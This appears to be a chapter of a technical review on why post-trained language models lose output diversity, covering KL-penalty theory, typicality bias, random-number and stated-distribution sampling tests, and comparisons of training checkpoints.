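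### Reversing the penalty

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The penalty in the formula above, KL(π‖π_ref), is the reverse KL, and swapping the distributions gives the forward KL. Textbooks describe the reverse KL as mode-seeking and the forward KL as mass-covering, so using the forward KL as the penalty is a natural proposal.

GX-Chen and colleagues argue that the textbook labels for reverse and forward KL don't apply to language models. The labels come from cases where the fitted distribution is too simple for its target. If someone fits a single bell curve to a target with two peaks, minimising the reverse KL puts the curve on one peak, while minimising the forward KL stretches it across both. A language model is flexible enough to reproduce both peaks, and both divergences reach zero when it matches the target. The variety of the trained model's answers depends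 on the optimum that the reward and the penalty create together.

With a forward penalty, that optimum is λ π_ref(y) / [Λ − r(y)], where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities add up to 1. High-reward answers still gain probability at the expense of the rest, and answers with equal rewards again keep their relative odds from the reference model. If there are two possible answers, equally likely under the reference model and with rewards 0.2 apart, the higher-reward answer gets 81% of the probability at λ = 0.1 and 89% at λ = 0.05. With the reverse penalty, it gets 88% and 98%.

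The forward penalty nevertheless preserves much more of the second answer's share when λ is very small. At λ = 0.001 the second answer keeps about a quarter of one percent, compared with around 10⁻⁸⁷ under the reverse penalty. The same λ does not mean quite the same thing under both penalties, but as λ falls, the second answer's share shrinks roughly in proportion to λ under the forward penalty and exponentially under the reverse. GX-Chen and colleagues are right that switching to the forward penalty is not a cure, though by their own formula it should make complete collapse less likely. Some developers may already have used the forward penalty by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a popular reinforcement learning algorithm for language models, had estimated the forward KL when it was meant to estimate the reverse.

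### Reward without a penalty

If a developer removes the penalty altogether, the optimum puts all the probability on the answers with the highest reward. When several answers tie, any split between them is equally good, so the objective doesn't determine how varied the model will be. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, looked instead at how the probabilities move during training. They considered a simplified learner that chooses among a fixed set of answers, has one adjustable logit for each, and follows the gradient of expected reward in very small steps. For any two answers i and j, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities changes at the rate

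p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the average reward at that moment. Because the probability multiplies the advantage, a common answer gains faster than a rare one with the same advantage. That makes the common answer more common still, which increases its next gain. A rare answer can fall behind even if it is better. Suppose one answer has a probability of 40 percent and a reward of 0.8, another has 1 percent and a reward of 1, and all others earn 0.2. The rates for the two are about 0.14 and 0.006, so at first the weaker answer pulls further ahead.

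Sinha and colleagues add that this happens even when all rewards are equal, but their equation only partly supports that claim. If every answer earns the same reward, every advantage is zero and the probabilities don't change. The feedback depends on there being some worse answers, which raise the advantage of the good ones. Suppose two correct answers have probabilities of 40 and 10 percent, and the other 50 percent is wrong. In a numerical solution of the equation, by the time the wrong answers have fallen to about 5 percent, the odds between the two correct answers have risen from 4 to 1 to about 14 to 1, and the rarer one has dropped from 10 percent to about 6. The drift slows as the errors disappear, because the advantage of the correct answers shrinks. Training can therefore reduce variety even among correct answers, an effect the KL formula did not account for.

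It is less certain how far the result applies to real language models. The result depends on the update rule. Under the natural gradient, which computes each step differently, the log ratio changes at a rate equal to the difference in reward, so the odds between equally good answers stay the same. The paper's abstract describes this second rule, although its theorem states the first. A language model also has no separate logit for each complete answer, so an update that favours one answer changes the probability of similar ones.

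The paper also states that its equation holds regardless of KL regularisation "as long as the objective remains expected return". But adding a KL penalty changes the objective. The pull toward the reference then grows as the model moves away, until it balances the push toward collapse at π*. Sinha and colleagues later describe the penalty as opposing the collapse and needing careful tuning.

Their most direct test used a small grid world in which several symmetric regions had the same high reward. The policy trained with GRPO ended up with most of its probability on one region, despite an entropy bonus. Random differences early in training presumably determined which region. The result supports the feedback mechanism, but the policy started without the broad knowledge that a pretrained language model has.

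*Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation* (2023), a blog post responding to the wedding-party story, made the related argument that many reinforcement learning methods can keep updating a network without limit for one kind of rewarded event, such as writing a wedding-related word. The post proposed an update that would move the model by a fixed amount for a fixed reward, and reported mixed results beyond the simplest settings.

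### Raters who prefer familiar text

Most of the arguments so far don't depend on what raters like. Zhang and colleagues argue that raters consistently favour familiar-sounding text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They draw on psychological research showing that people like things more after repeated exposure, and that text that is easy to process seems more truthful and better written. Raters choosing between two equally good answers should therefore tend to pick the one that sounds more familiar.

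To put this into the mathematics, Zhang and colleagues use the base model's log-probability as a measure of how typical an answer is. They write the reward as

r(y) = r_true(y) + α log π_ref(y),

where r_true is the real usefulness of the answer and α is the strength of the bias (they also include a noise term, which does not affect the result). Putting this reward into the formula for the optimum gives a factor exp([α/λ] log π_ref(y)), which is the same as π_ref(y) raised to the power α/λ. Multiplying it by the π_ref(y) that was already there gives

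π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ · exp(r_true(y)/λ), with γ = 1 + α/λ.

Any positive α makes the power γ larger than 1. The last factor is the same for all equally useful answers, so the optimum among them is the reference distribution raised to the power γ and rescaled. This shifts probability towards the more familiar answers, even though they are no more useful than the others. If α equals λ, for example, γ is 2. Three equally good answers with reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then have squares of 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, which rescale to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The effect resembles a lower temperature, except that it applies to whole answers and is built into the trained model.

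Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated each answer separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how typical each answer was by its average log-probability per token under two base models. More typical answers tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimated α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5 Base, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

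Under the Bradley–Terry model, this is a moderate preference. If the tokens of one answer are on average 2.7 times as likely as those of the other (a difference of 1 in average log-probability), raters would prefer the more likely answer about 64 to 66 percent of the time. With a difference of 0.2, they would prefer it about 53 percent of the time.

The estimate of 0.57 is for log-probability per token, but the formula for γ uses the log-probability of the complete answer, so the estimate has to be divided by the answer's length to get α. For answers of 200 tokens, α is 0.57/200, or about 0.003, which gives a power of 1.03 at λ = 0.1, 1.29 at λ = 0.01 and about 3.9 at λ = 0.001. Without the division, the power at λ = 0.1 would be 6.7, which would concentrate almost any distribution on its most likely answer. The measurement is good evidence that the bias exists in this dataset, but the narrowing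 it causes could be slight or severe, depending on the length of the answers and on λ.

The test also controls only for correctness. An answer with clumsy sentences or a confusing order is less probable under a base model and also less helpful, even if every fact is right. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a preference for better writing. HelpSteer's correctness ratings also provide little evidence about whether people would pick the more familiar of two poems or two jokes, and Zhang and colleagues expect the bias to matter most in choices like these.

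The derivation also uses the same model to represent what raters find familiar and to set the KL penalty. Raters' sense of the familiar presumably resembles a base model trained on a large share of the web, but the KL penalty normally refers to the model after supervised fine-tuning. With two different models, the optimum is the fine-tuned model's distribution multiplied by a power of the base model's. This still favours typical answers, but it does not exactly sharpen either distribution.

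The theory predicts that, among equally good answers, the tuned model's favourite should also be the base model's, because raising probabilities to a power above 1 never changes their order. ChatGPT's jokes fit this prediction, since the most frequent ones were already widespread on the internet. The random numbers do not, because text-davinci-002 and the base models had different favourites. The misspelling "postponees" in the over-optimised summaries doesn't fit either, since it is not typical text. Typicality bias may well explain stale jokes but not every case of mode collapse. Zhang and colleagues go further and call it a fundamental cause that would persist even with a perfect reward model. They used the theory to develop verbalized sampling, a prompting method in which the user asks the model for several answers with their probabilities.

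### Concentration as Bayesian updating

The optimum under a KL penalty never removes an answer completely. The exponential of a finite number is positive, so as long as λ is above zero, every answer that the reference model could give remains possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL Penalties is Better Viewed as Bayesian Inference* that maximising reward alone is the wrong objective for a language model because its solution is a degenerate distribution. The optimum under the penalty has the same form as Bayes' rule, which updates a prior belief by multiplying it by the likelihood of new evidence. The reference model is the prior, exp(r(y)/λ) is the likelihood, and π* is the posterior.

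This makes the narrowing seem reasonable, because evidence ought to concentrate beliefs, and a model that has learned what people want from an answer should give a narrower range of answers than one that has not. xuan, a commenter under janus's post, similarly described a base model as a mixture of many speakers with different goals, which ratings narrow to the speakers raters approve of. Gwern added that this would remove uncertainty about who is writing but leave randomness that any writer would face, such as the output of a program. That could explain why text-davinci-002 still spread its numbers fairly evenly in a Python session.

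The Bayesian reading justifies the narrowing only if the reward is as strong a piece of evidence as dividing it by λ makes it. Halving λ squares the likelihood, as Bayes' rule would if the same evidence arrived twice from independent sources. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.05 therefore counts each rater's judgement twenty times. Between the first and last rows of the table, this raises the posterior from 55 percent, which matches the preference among raters, to 98 percent, with no new information about what people like. Reward models also make mistakes, and a small λ magnifies them along with the real preferences.

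A positive probability also doesn't help a user who never sees the answer. An answer with a probability of 2 percent appears on average once in fifty samples at temperature 1, and top-p sampling at 0.9 removes it entirely if the model makes the choice at a single token. An answer with a probability of 10⁻⁴³ will, in practice, never appear.

A request for a random number is a hard case for this defence. If 17 and 71 are equally good replies, ratings give no reason to prefer either, and a correct update would keep their relative odds the same as in the reference model. A model that moves most of its probability to 97 has either learned from noise or started from a reference that was already uneven. If the user asked for each number to be equally likely, reproducing an uneven reference would also be wrong, even if the training followed Bayes' rule exactly.

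## Tests that ask for a random choice or a stated distribution

When a prompt asks for a random number or a coin flip, researchers know the right distribution and can measure a model's total variation distance from it. The 2023 comparison of text-davinci-003 with related models found no consistent effect of tuning on such requests, but it covered only five prompts and one company's models. Later studies tested many more pairs of base and tuned models, and the tuned model almost always did worse.

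### Exact probabilities for integers

Ansari asked 18 lines of open models for a random integer from 1 to N, for five values of N between 5 and 100, and calculated the exact probability of each complete answer from its tokens. Many models have one token for "17" and another for "17" with a space in front, and the end of the prompt affects which is more likely, so he added the probabilities of both. He then divided by the total for all valid integers, so that a model that often opens with "Sure" would not look uneven for that reason alone. As a check, he drew 5,000 samples from one model. The most common number made up 58.7 percent of the valid samples, compared with a calculated 57.9 percent.

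Fifteen lines had a base model and a tuned model that both gave usable answers. At N = 30, all 15 tuned models were further from an even split than their base models. Five of the pairs show the range:

| Model | TV, base | TV, tuned | Base favourite | Tuned favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.135 | 0.966 | 5 | 17 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.445 | 0.960 | 17 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.107 | 0.623 | 25 | 14 |
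| OLMo 2 7B | 0.063 | 0.520 | 19 | 17 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 0.145 | 0.260 | 17 | 17 |

A model that always gives the same number has a distance of 0.967, the largest possible at N = 30. The tuned Gemma 3 4B gives 17 with a probability of 0.9996. Sampling settings explain very little of the distance, since at temperature 1, top-p sampling at 0.95 added a median of 0.035 and at most 0.082.

Only three of the 15 tuned models kept their base model's favourite number. The theory of typicality bias predicts that the favourite will stay the same, but most pairs are a weak test of this because the base model chose almost evenly and hardly had a favourite. The result for Qwen3 1.7B is harder to reconcile with the theory. Its base model gave 17 a probability of 18 percent, more than five times the even share, and its tuned model gave 17 only 0.04 percent. If every number had earned the same reward, optimal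 training under a KL penalty would have kept the numbers' relative odds. Something in the training must therefore have favoured some numbers over others, perhaps a few example answers or errors in a reward model. Ansari did not examine the training data.

The tuned models did avoid some of the same numbers. At N = 100, base models chose the multiples of 10 from 10 to 90 about 92 percent as often as they would if every number were equally likely, while the typical tuned model almost never chose them. Base models chose the endpoints, 1 and N, about 30 to 60 percent as often as an average number in between, and tuned models practically never chose them. People seem to avoid endpoints too. In older research that Ansari cites, the psychologists Kubovy and Psotka suggested that people rule out endpoints because they want an answer that looks spontaneous, and 28 percent of 1,770 people asked for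 a digit from 0 to 9 chose 7. At N = 10, 7 was also the most common choice in 28 of 33 tests of tuned models. Ansari suggests that post-training data may carry such human habits, though the psychologists' explanation does not cover avoiding round numbers.

None of these models has more than 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the results come from one English prompt. The base and tuned models also saw different formats. The base models continued a list with two worked examples (answers 4 and 9), while the tuned models received a chat request and a reply that already began "Answer:". The examples might have made the base models' answers more varied, since janus found that a few varied examples reduced repetition in text-davinci-002.

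### Sequences and games

West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, gave their base models no worked examples and still found the same difference. They compared the base Llama 3.1 with Meta's tuned version and with Tülu 3 versions taken after SFT, after DPO and after the full recipe, all at both 8 and 70 billion parameters. When asked for an integer from 0 to 10, all the tuned models favoured 7, and their chi-square distance from an even split was roughly ten or more times the base model's. Among the tuned models, the SFT version came closest to an even split. The base model also leaned slightly towards 7, so here tuning did strengthen an existing preference, as typicality bias predicts. The 70-billion-parameter versions were all less even than the smaller ones.

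When West and Potts asked for ten numbers in one answer, the overall frequencies became much more even. But ten fair draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats. The base models came close to this, while the tuned models most often included none. The frequencies were more even partly because the tuned models tended not to repeat numbers they had already written, which makes the later numbers easier to guess.

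Being predictable is a disadvantage in games such as rock paper scissors. West and Potts had each model play 500 games of ten rounds against a program that could read the model's probabilities and always played the move that beat the model's most likely choice. A player who chose each move with equal probability would win as often as it lost, on average. The larger base model won 34 percent of rounds and lost 49 percent, while Meta's tuned version won 17 percent and lost 67 percent. In a hiding game, a player who chose evenly among the hiding places would escape the seeker about 86 percent of the time. The larger base model escaped 76 percent of the time, and its tuned versions escaped 31 to 53 percent of the time. The tuned models also became more predictable after a win or a tie than after a loss.

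These scores show the worst case, because an ordinary opponent can't read a model's probabilities. But someone who had watched the same model play many games could come close to that worst case.

### When the prompt states the probabilities

A request for "a random number" may not make clear that every number should be equally likely. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) removed this ambiguity by putting the probabilities in the prompt. Most of its tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 200 separate calls for each prompt at temperature 1.

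When asked for a uniform random integer from 1 to 100, GPT-4o answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. When told not to pick 42, it answered 37 in 52 percent of calls. When asked to choose A with probability 70 percent and B with probability 30 percent, it chose A all 200 times, and when the probabilities were swapped, it chose B all 200 times. Another test asked it to give 1 and 5 half the time each and never give 2, 3 or 4. It never gave 2, 3 or 4, as instructed, but it also never gave 5.

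GPT-4o evidently used the stated probabilities to pick the likelier option. This fits Paul Christiano's description of a model that answers a question as well as it can instead of sampling. Always choosing A would be the best way to guess someone else's draw, but the task was to make the draw. The token probabilities support this reading. When the prompt stated no probabilities, GPT-4o made A about 670 times as likely as B. When the prompt gave B a 30 percent chance, that ratio rose to about 2.5 million to 1, which is too large for any temperature OpenAI allows to undo.

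To see whether tuning was responsible, Jang and colleagues ran five targets on three families of open models: an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and two uneven choices among five. These are the average distances from the target:

| Family | TV, base | TV, tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

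The one exception within these averages was the 70/30 choice, where the tuned Llama missed the target by 0.02 and its base model missed it by 0.15. The base models were also unreliable, and all three missed the uneven five-way targets by at least 0.30. Mistral's public description of its tuned model mentions SFT but not RLHF, so a large gap can apparently appear without RLHF.

For OLMo 2, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage, the average distance rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after SFT, 0.411 after DPO and 0.442 after RLVR. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures don't show how much DPO or RLVR would have raised the distance on its own. But they are evidence against any explanation that attributes the whole increase to a single stage.

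Jang and colleagues found that a long period of further training did not have the same effect when the data were not instructions. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which its developers made by training the Qwen2.5 base model on trillions more tokens of such data. Its average distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far below the tuned model's 0.540.

They also varied the amount of tuning directly. They subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned model's weights to get the total change from tuning, then scaled that change by different amounts and added it to the base model. Scaling by 1 reproduces the tuned model, and scaling by 1.25 makes the change 25% larger.

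| Fraction of the change | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TV, OLMo 2, base to SFT | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| TV, Qwen2.5, base to tuned | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

Every model in this table received the same prompt with three worked examples, so format cannot explain the rise. The tuned Qwen2.5 scored 0.459 with this prompt and 0.540 with its usual chat format in the earlier tests, which suggests that format accounted for about a quarter of the original gap between it and its base model. For OLMo 2 after SFT, format made almost no difference (0.317 against 0.321). The rise with a shared prompt is the best evidence in these tests that the change in weights causes the worse sampling, although it comes from only two families of models with about 7 billion parameters.

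First-token probabilities show the same contrast in newer models. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) asked models for a digit from 0 to 9 with reasoning turned off. OLMo 3 7B Think gave the digit 3 a probability of 69 percent, while its base model gave no digit more than 14 percent.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

GPT-4o could state the distributions that it failed to sample from. On the five targets, its single draws had an average total variation distance (TV) of 0.52. Jang and colleagues tried seven other prompts, including ones that told the model how biased its earlier answers had been, showed it twenty correctly distributed examples, or asked it to reason in steps. The average TV stayed between 0.43 and 0.52. It fell to 0.03 when they asked for a list of twenty draws in one answer, or for a table of probabilities.

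The prompts in these tests state the probabilities, so describing the distribution well takes little more than repeating them. The low error does rule out a misunderstanding of the target, but it doesn't show that GPT-4o can sample once it has room to write a list. Across ten separate lists for the same target, the twenty entries came in nearly the same order, and the coin flips tended to alternate between heads and tails. GPT-4o was arranging entries to fit the target proportions rather than sampling. When Jang and colleagues shortened the list to one entry, the model failed again.

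One of the seven prompts shows why reasoning did not help. GPT-4o had to think of a random number between 0 and 1 and, for the 70/30 target, choose A if the number was below 0.7. It followed this procedure correctly in all 200 attempts, but its numbers all fell between 0.23 and 0.65, so it always chose A.

In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) report a larger mismatch in a small Qwen2.5 model. The model gave heads a probability of 68 percent for a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. They then trained the model to sample more accurately.

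### Simulated survey respondents

The gap between describing a distribution and drawing from it matters to social scientists who use language models in place of survey respondents. They give the model a persona, specifying details such as gender, age, income and party, and ask it a survey question. They repeat this with many personas to estimate how a population would answer. The method assumes that each answer is a draw from the range of answers such people would give.

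Jang and colleagues tested the assumption with GPT-4o on questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They made 50 calls for each of 100 persona-question pairs, and for 57 pairs the answer never changed. The personas specified only race, sex, age, education, income and party, and people who share all six still disagree. A fixed answer would be reasonable if each persona instead represented one individual, who would answer fairly consistently.

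The pooled answers were also inaccurate, with an average TV of 0.46 from Pew's results over 100 questions with 100 personas each. Asking GPT-4o once per question to describe the population's answers, without personas, gave an average TV of 0.22. Choosing personas to match the people who had answered each question did not improve the simulation (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where GPT-4o's descriptions were least accurate, they were closer to Pew's results than the simulation was (0.34 against 0.49). Jang and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions may be less accurate for populations that the training data cover poorly.

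For simulations that need a separate answer from each persona, the researchers vary the prompt. Each call uses a randomly chosen order for the answer options, one of three phrasings of the question and one of three positions for the persona. This reduced the error from 0.46 to 0.36 with the same number of calls. In tests on 13 questions, changing only the order gave 60 percent of the improvement and changing only the phrasing gave 56 percent, while random changes to spacing, punctuation and opening words gave 13 percent. The spread comes from pooling the different near-fixed answers that different versions of the prompt produce, and the method doesn't teach the model to sample.

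Almost any added variety would bring such concentrated answers closer to the survey, so a lower error alone would not show that the variety was realistic. Two other results suggest that some of it was. The differences between Democratic and Republican personas followed those in Pew's data more closely (the correlation rose from 0.57 to 0.68). In two open models, the pooled answers also moved towards the distribution the model gave when asked to describe the population. All the survey experiments used tuned models, so they show the effects of the failure but not whether tuning caused it.

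### Commercial models in 2026

Commercial developers rarely release their base models, so tests of their products can show only whether the failure persists. Jang and colleagues found large differences between models. When asked for a random integer from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 in all 200 calls, and Gemini 3 Flash answered 42 in 91 percent. GPT-5.4's answers varied much more. It gave 59 different numbers, and its most common answer, 73, made up 11 percent of the total, but the distribution was still far from even.

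*UnpredictaBench* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) contains 448 problems with known distributions, ranging from named statistical distributions to the output of short programs, and collects 100 separate answers to each. A model passed a problem if a statistical test could not clearly distinguish its answers from real draws. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.4 passed 15 percent and Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5 percent. The best model, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, passed 33 percent. Much of the difficulty seems to come from making each draw in a separate call. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every distribution under that condition, while the best model passed 40 percent when it could write all its draws in one answer.

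Models from the second half of 2026 still fail simple versions of the test. *Bongard* (2026), which introduces a competing kind of decision model, reports that four of eight chat models, including Grok 4.7 and Qwen3.8 Max, called a coin flip "heads" 40 times out of 40. Seven of the eight gave 7 for a ten-sided die in at least 95 percent of trials. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems about 200 times each for six numbers from 1 to 49. There are nearly 14 million possible tickets, so even one repeat in 200 fair draws would be unlikely. Grok 4.5 gave 93 different tickets, and GPT-5.6 Luna gave only 8, one of which made up half its answers. Żatuchin, who runs a company that sells measurements of AI systems, did not rule out that some providers returned stored answers to repeated prompts.

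The most careful of these tests is an experiment by an economist. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, asked Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash to choose between two letters with stated probabilities, from 1/100 to 99/100. All three reasoned before answering. Whenever the probabilities were unequal, Haiku and Gemini always chose the likelier letter, and Luna chose the other one in 6 of 960 replies. Giving the models a tool that returns a random number between 0 and 1 nearly solved the problem:

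| Model | Average error, no tool | Average error, with tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16.8 points | 2.1 points |
| GPT-6 Luna | 18.7 points | 2.7 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.5 points | 3.0 points |

Perfect sampling would give an error of about 2.5 points with this number of calls, so the models could use a random number correctly once they had one.

Reasoning can make the failure worse. It raised the error of Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, from 9.1 to 18.4 points. Foster also had the models play matching pennies, a game in which a predictable player loses money to an opponent who notices the pattern. In many of the replies he read, the model worked out the right random mixture and then argued for a single move. In one, Gemma 4 wrote that it should be flipping a coin, added "But since I have to pick one," and picked the move with the larger prize. When one move's prize was large,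 the models that reasoned chose it at least 95 percent of the time. In an earlier experiment with the same payoffs, 96 percent of the people chose it too.

Foster's results also show that averages can hide a fixed answer. When the payoffs gave no reason to prefer either move, the three commercial models nearly always chose the move listed first in the prompt. Foster listed each move first equally often, so on average the models chose each move 50 percent of the time, as they would have by flipping a fair coin.

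The tool helped less in the game because the models could decide whether to use it. Haiku and Luna usually did, and Foster found no clear way for an opponent to exploit them. Gemini used it in only 38 percent of decisions when the prize was largest, and an informed opponent could still profit.

### How much this says about open-ended answers

A model that always picks 42 when asked for a random number could still write varied stories. A number is usually only one or two tokens long, so a single skewed probability can determine the whole answer, while a story has hundreds of tokens where sampling can change its course. Writing a story also doesn't require matching stated probabilities. A model may fail to randomise because it treats "choose A with probability 70 percent" as a question with a best answer, and that mistake need not affect its poems.

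Jang and colleagues asked four tuned models five open questions, such as what the country's most important problem is or which American city the respondent lives in. The answers ranged from nearly fixed to very varied. Qwen3 8B's answers about its city had an entropy equivalent to only 1.5 equally likely cities. Llama 3.1 8B, which had done badly on the stated distributions, gave the equivalent of about 120 different answers when asked 200 times about the most important problem, although different wordings of the same problem counted separately. Asking the questions in ten different ways multiplied the effective number of answers by about 2.7 on average, but changing only spacing and punctuation had almost no effect.

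Abaskohi and colleagues compared seven models' UnpredictaBench scores with their results on two tests of creative and varied writing. Models that scored higher on UnpredictaBench tended to score higher on measures that combine variety with quality, with correlations between 0.65 and 0.78. The correlation with variety alone was −0.21, but it is negative only because of one very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, whose answers were extremely varied and mostly poor. Without that model, the published scores give a correlation of about +0.58. Seven models are too few for a firm conclusion, and more capable models may simply be better at both random sampling and writing.

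Some ordinary writing tasks contain a random choice that the user never mentions. Gu and colleagues asked Gemini models to write a multiple-choice question with four options and mark the correct one. The models put the correct answer at C far too often, so a student could gain marks by guessing C. The failure to randomise on request also appears in this task, and it probably affects other arbitrary details, such as which of several equally good options a model lists first.

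West and Potts also ran a small poetry contest between the larger base Llama 3.1 and two of its tuned versions. Each model wrote five four-line poems on each of four everyday topics, and people compared pairs of poems for originality, pleasantness or overall preference. The base model, which had also been the best at random numbers, wrote the most original poem on all four topics but never the most pleasant one. People's overall preferences rose somewhat with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) and were almost unrelated to originality (−0.08). Because readers judged the originality of single poems, the contest did not measure how much each model's poems differed from one another.

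## Comparing checkpoints before and after each training stage

Most of the tests in the previous section compared a base model with a finished tuned model. Finding out which part of post-training narrows the answers requires copies of the same model saved between stages. The OLMo 2 checkpoints made this comparison possible for random choices, and other researchers have made it for summaries, stories, code and mathematics.

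### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained Meta's LLaMA 7B to summarise Reddit posts, first by SFT on about 120,000 posts with summaries, and then by RLHF with a reward model trained on about 64,000 human comparisons. They drew 16 summaries of each of 500 posts from the SFT model and from the RLHF model, at temperature 1. The RLHF model's summaries of the same post were much more alike than the SFT model's, in wording and in meaning as measured by embeddings. A third measure, which counts how often one summary contradicts or implies another, showed no meaningful difference.

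Kirk and colleagues also took one summary from each of many different posts, to see whether the model wrote the same way about everything. By this measure, the RLHF model was only slightly less varied than the SFT model. For comparison, they tested best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 summaries and the one the reward model scores highest is kept. Those summaries were at least as varied across posts as the SFT model's own. Selecting for high reward therefore can't by itself explain the RLHF model's loss of variety across posts, and something about the reinforcement learning must have added to it.

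The same tests on instruction-following models showed no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and RLHF. Kirk and colleagues suspected that their measures were the reason, because other researchers had designed them for answers about a sentence long. RLHF models also write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores. Another possible reason is that the SFT model had learned from answers by text-davinci-003, itself an RLHF model, so its own answers may already have been less varied.

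When Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty, the summaries of each post became less varied and generally worse, although in theory a heavier penalty should preserve more variety. The formula describes the best possible model for a given penalty, and these runs had probably not come close to it. At the least, developers can't rely on λ to control variety.

Kirk and colleagues did not measure the base model, so their result concerns only what RLHF removes after SFT. O'Mahony, Grinsztajn and colleagues measured each step of a similar pipeline in *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024). They found that SFT and reward-based training affect variety differently, depending on whether it is measured in single tokens or whole answers.

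### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

The release of Olmo 3 allowed a much fuller comparison. Karouzos and colleagues tested 13 of its checkpoints, all with 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, usually with 500 prompts per task and 16 answers per prompt. The checkpoints belong to three lines that share a base model. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, while Instruct models answer directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RLVR. The third line, RL-Zero, has six models trained from the base model with reinforcement learning alone. Karouzos and colleagues removed the written reasoning and measured only the final answers.

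The table shows the average change in semantic diversity at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's level.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

All the models used a temperature of 0.6, which is lower than the setting recommended for the base model. At its recommended setting, the base model's answers were about 14 percent more varied, so the comparison slightly understates the loss of variety.

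The Allen Institute started the Instruct line from the Think checkpoint, after that model's SFT stage, so the Instruct row reflects two rounds of SFT rather than one milder round applied to the base model. The model had 38 percent of the base model's variety after the first round and 62 percent after the second, with variety rising on 13 of the 15 tasks. This is direct evidence that SFT can widen a model's range of answers as well as narrow it, as the theory of imitation would suggest.

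Some of the regained variety was of little use. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, rated the Instruct model's summary above a reference summary only 20 percent of the time after SFT. DPO raised this to 95 percent and cut the average distance between summaries from 0.223 to 0.075. A user would presumably accept that loss of variety for the gain in quality. Quality improved less on other tasks, and on the forum posts that Kirk and colleagues had also used, DPO removed about a quarter of the remaining variety while the judge rated the summaries slightly lower.

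DPO had little effect in the Think line, probably because little variety remained after SFT. Reinforcement learning then increased variety slightly in the Think line and reduced it slightly in the Instruct line, although both used the same method. Some individual tests changed more than the average. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, DPO increased the variety of the Instruct model's answers by 21 points and reinforcement learning reduced it by 37.

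### Two teachers

Karouzos and colleagues attribute the steep fall in the Think line to its training data. The SFT stage used about 2.3 million worked answers, all written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. If two similar models approach most questions in the same way, a model that imitates them perfectly will too. The Instruct line's second round of SFT used about 2.2 million examples from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.

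This is a reasonable explanation, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. The Instruct data contain no written reasoning and include examples of calling software tools. Three of the named sources are also models from one company, so it isn't clear how much broader the sources are. Nobody trained two otherwise identical models, one on answers from two teachers and the other on answers from ten. The final results also limit how much the number of teachers can explain. Karouzos and colleagues blame the two teachers for the Think model's 78 percent loss on PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, but the Instruct model also lost 78 percent.

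They also tested whether reasoning first caused the narrowing, by making the Think models skip it. This barely changed the variety of answers on most tasks, and they conclude that it brought no recovery on any of them. Their figures show an exception for summaries. Skipping the reasoning doubled the average distance between the final Think model's summaries of forum posts, from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353. The judge's preference for those summaries fell from 38 to 13 percent. Outside summarisation, the narrowing appears to be in the model's weights.

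### More words for fewer ideas

The wording of answers often became more varied even as their meaning became more alike, most clearly in story writing. In the Think line, the wording score for stories rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final one, while the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score, which measures the effective number of different stories in 16 attempts, fell from 6.9 to 2.6. This score depends on the embedding model, so 2.6 is not a count of plots, but the fall is large and fits Gwern's complaint that a model can phrase every sentence differently and tell the same story.

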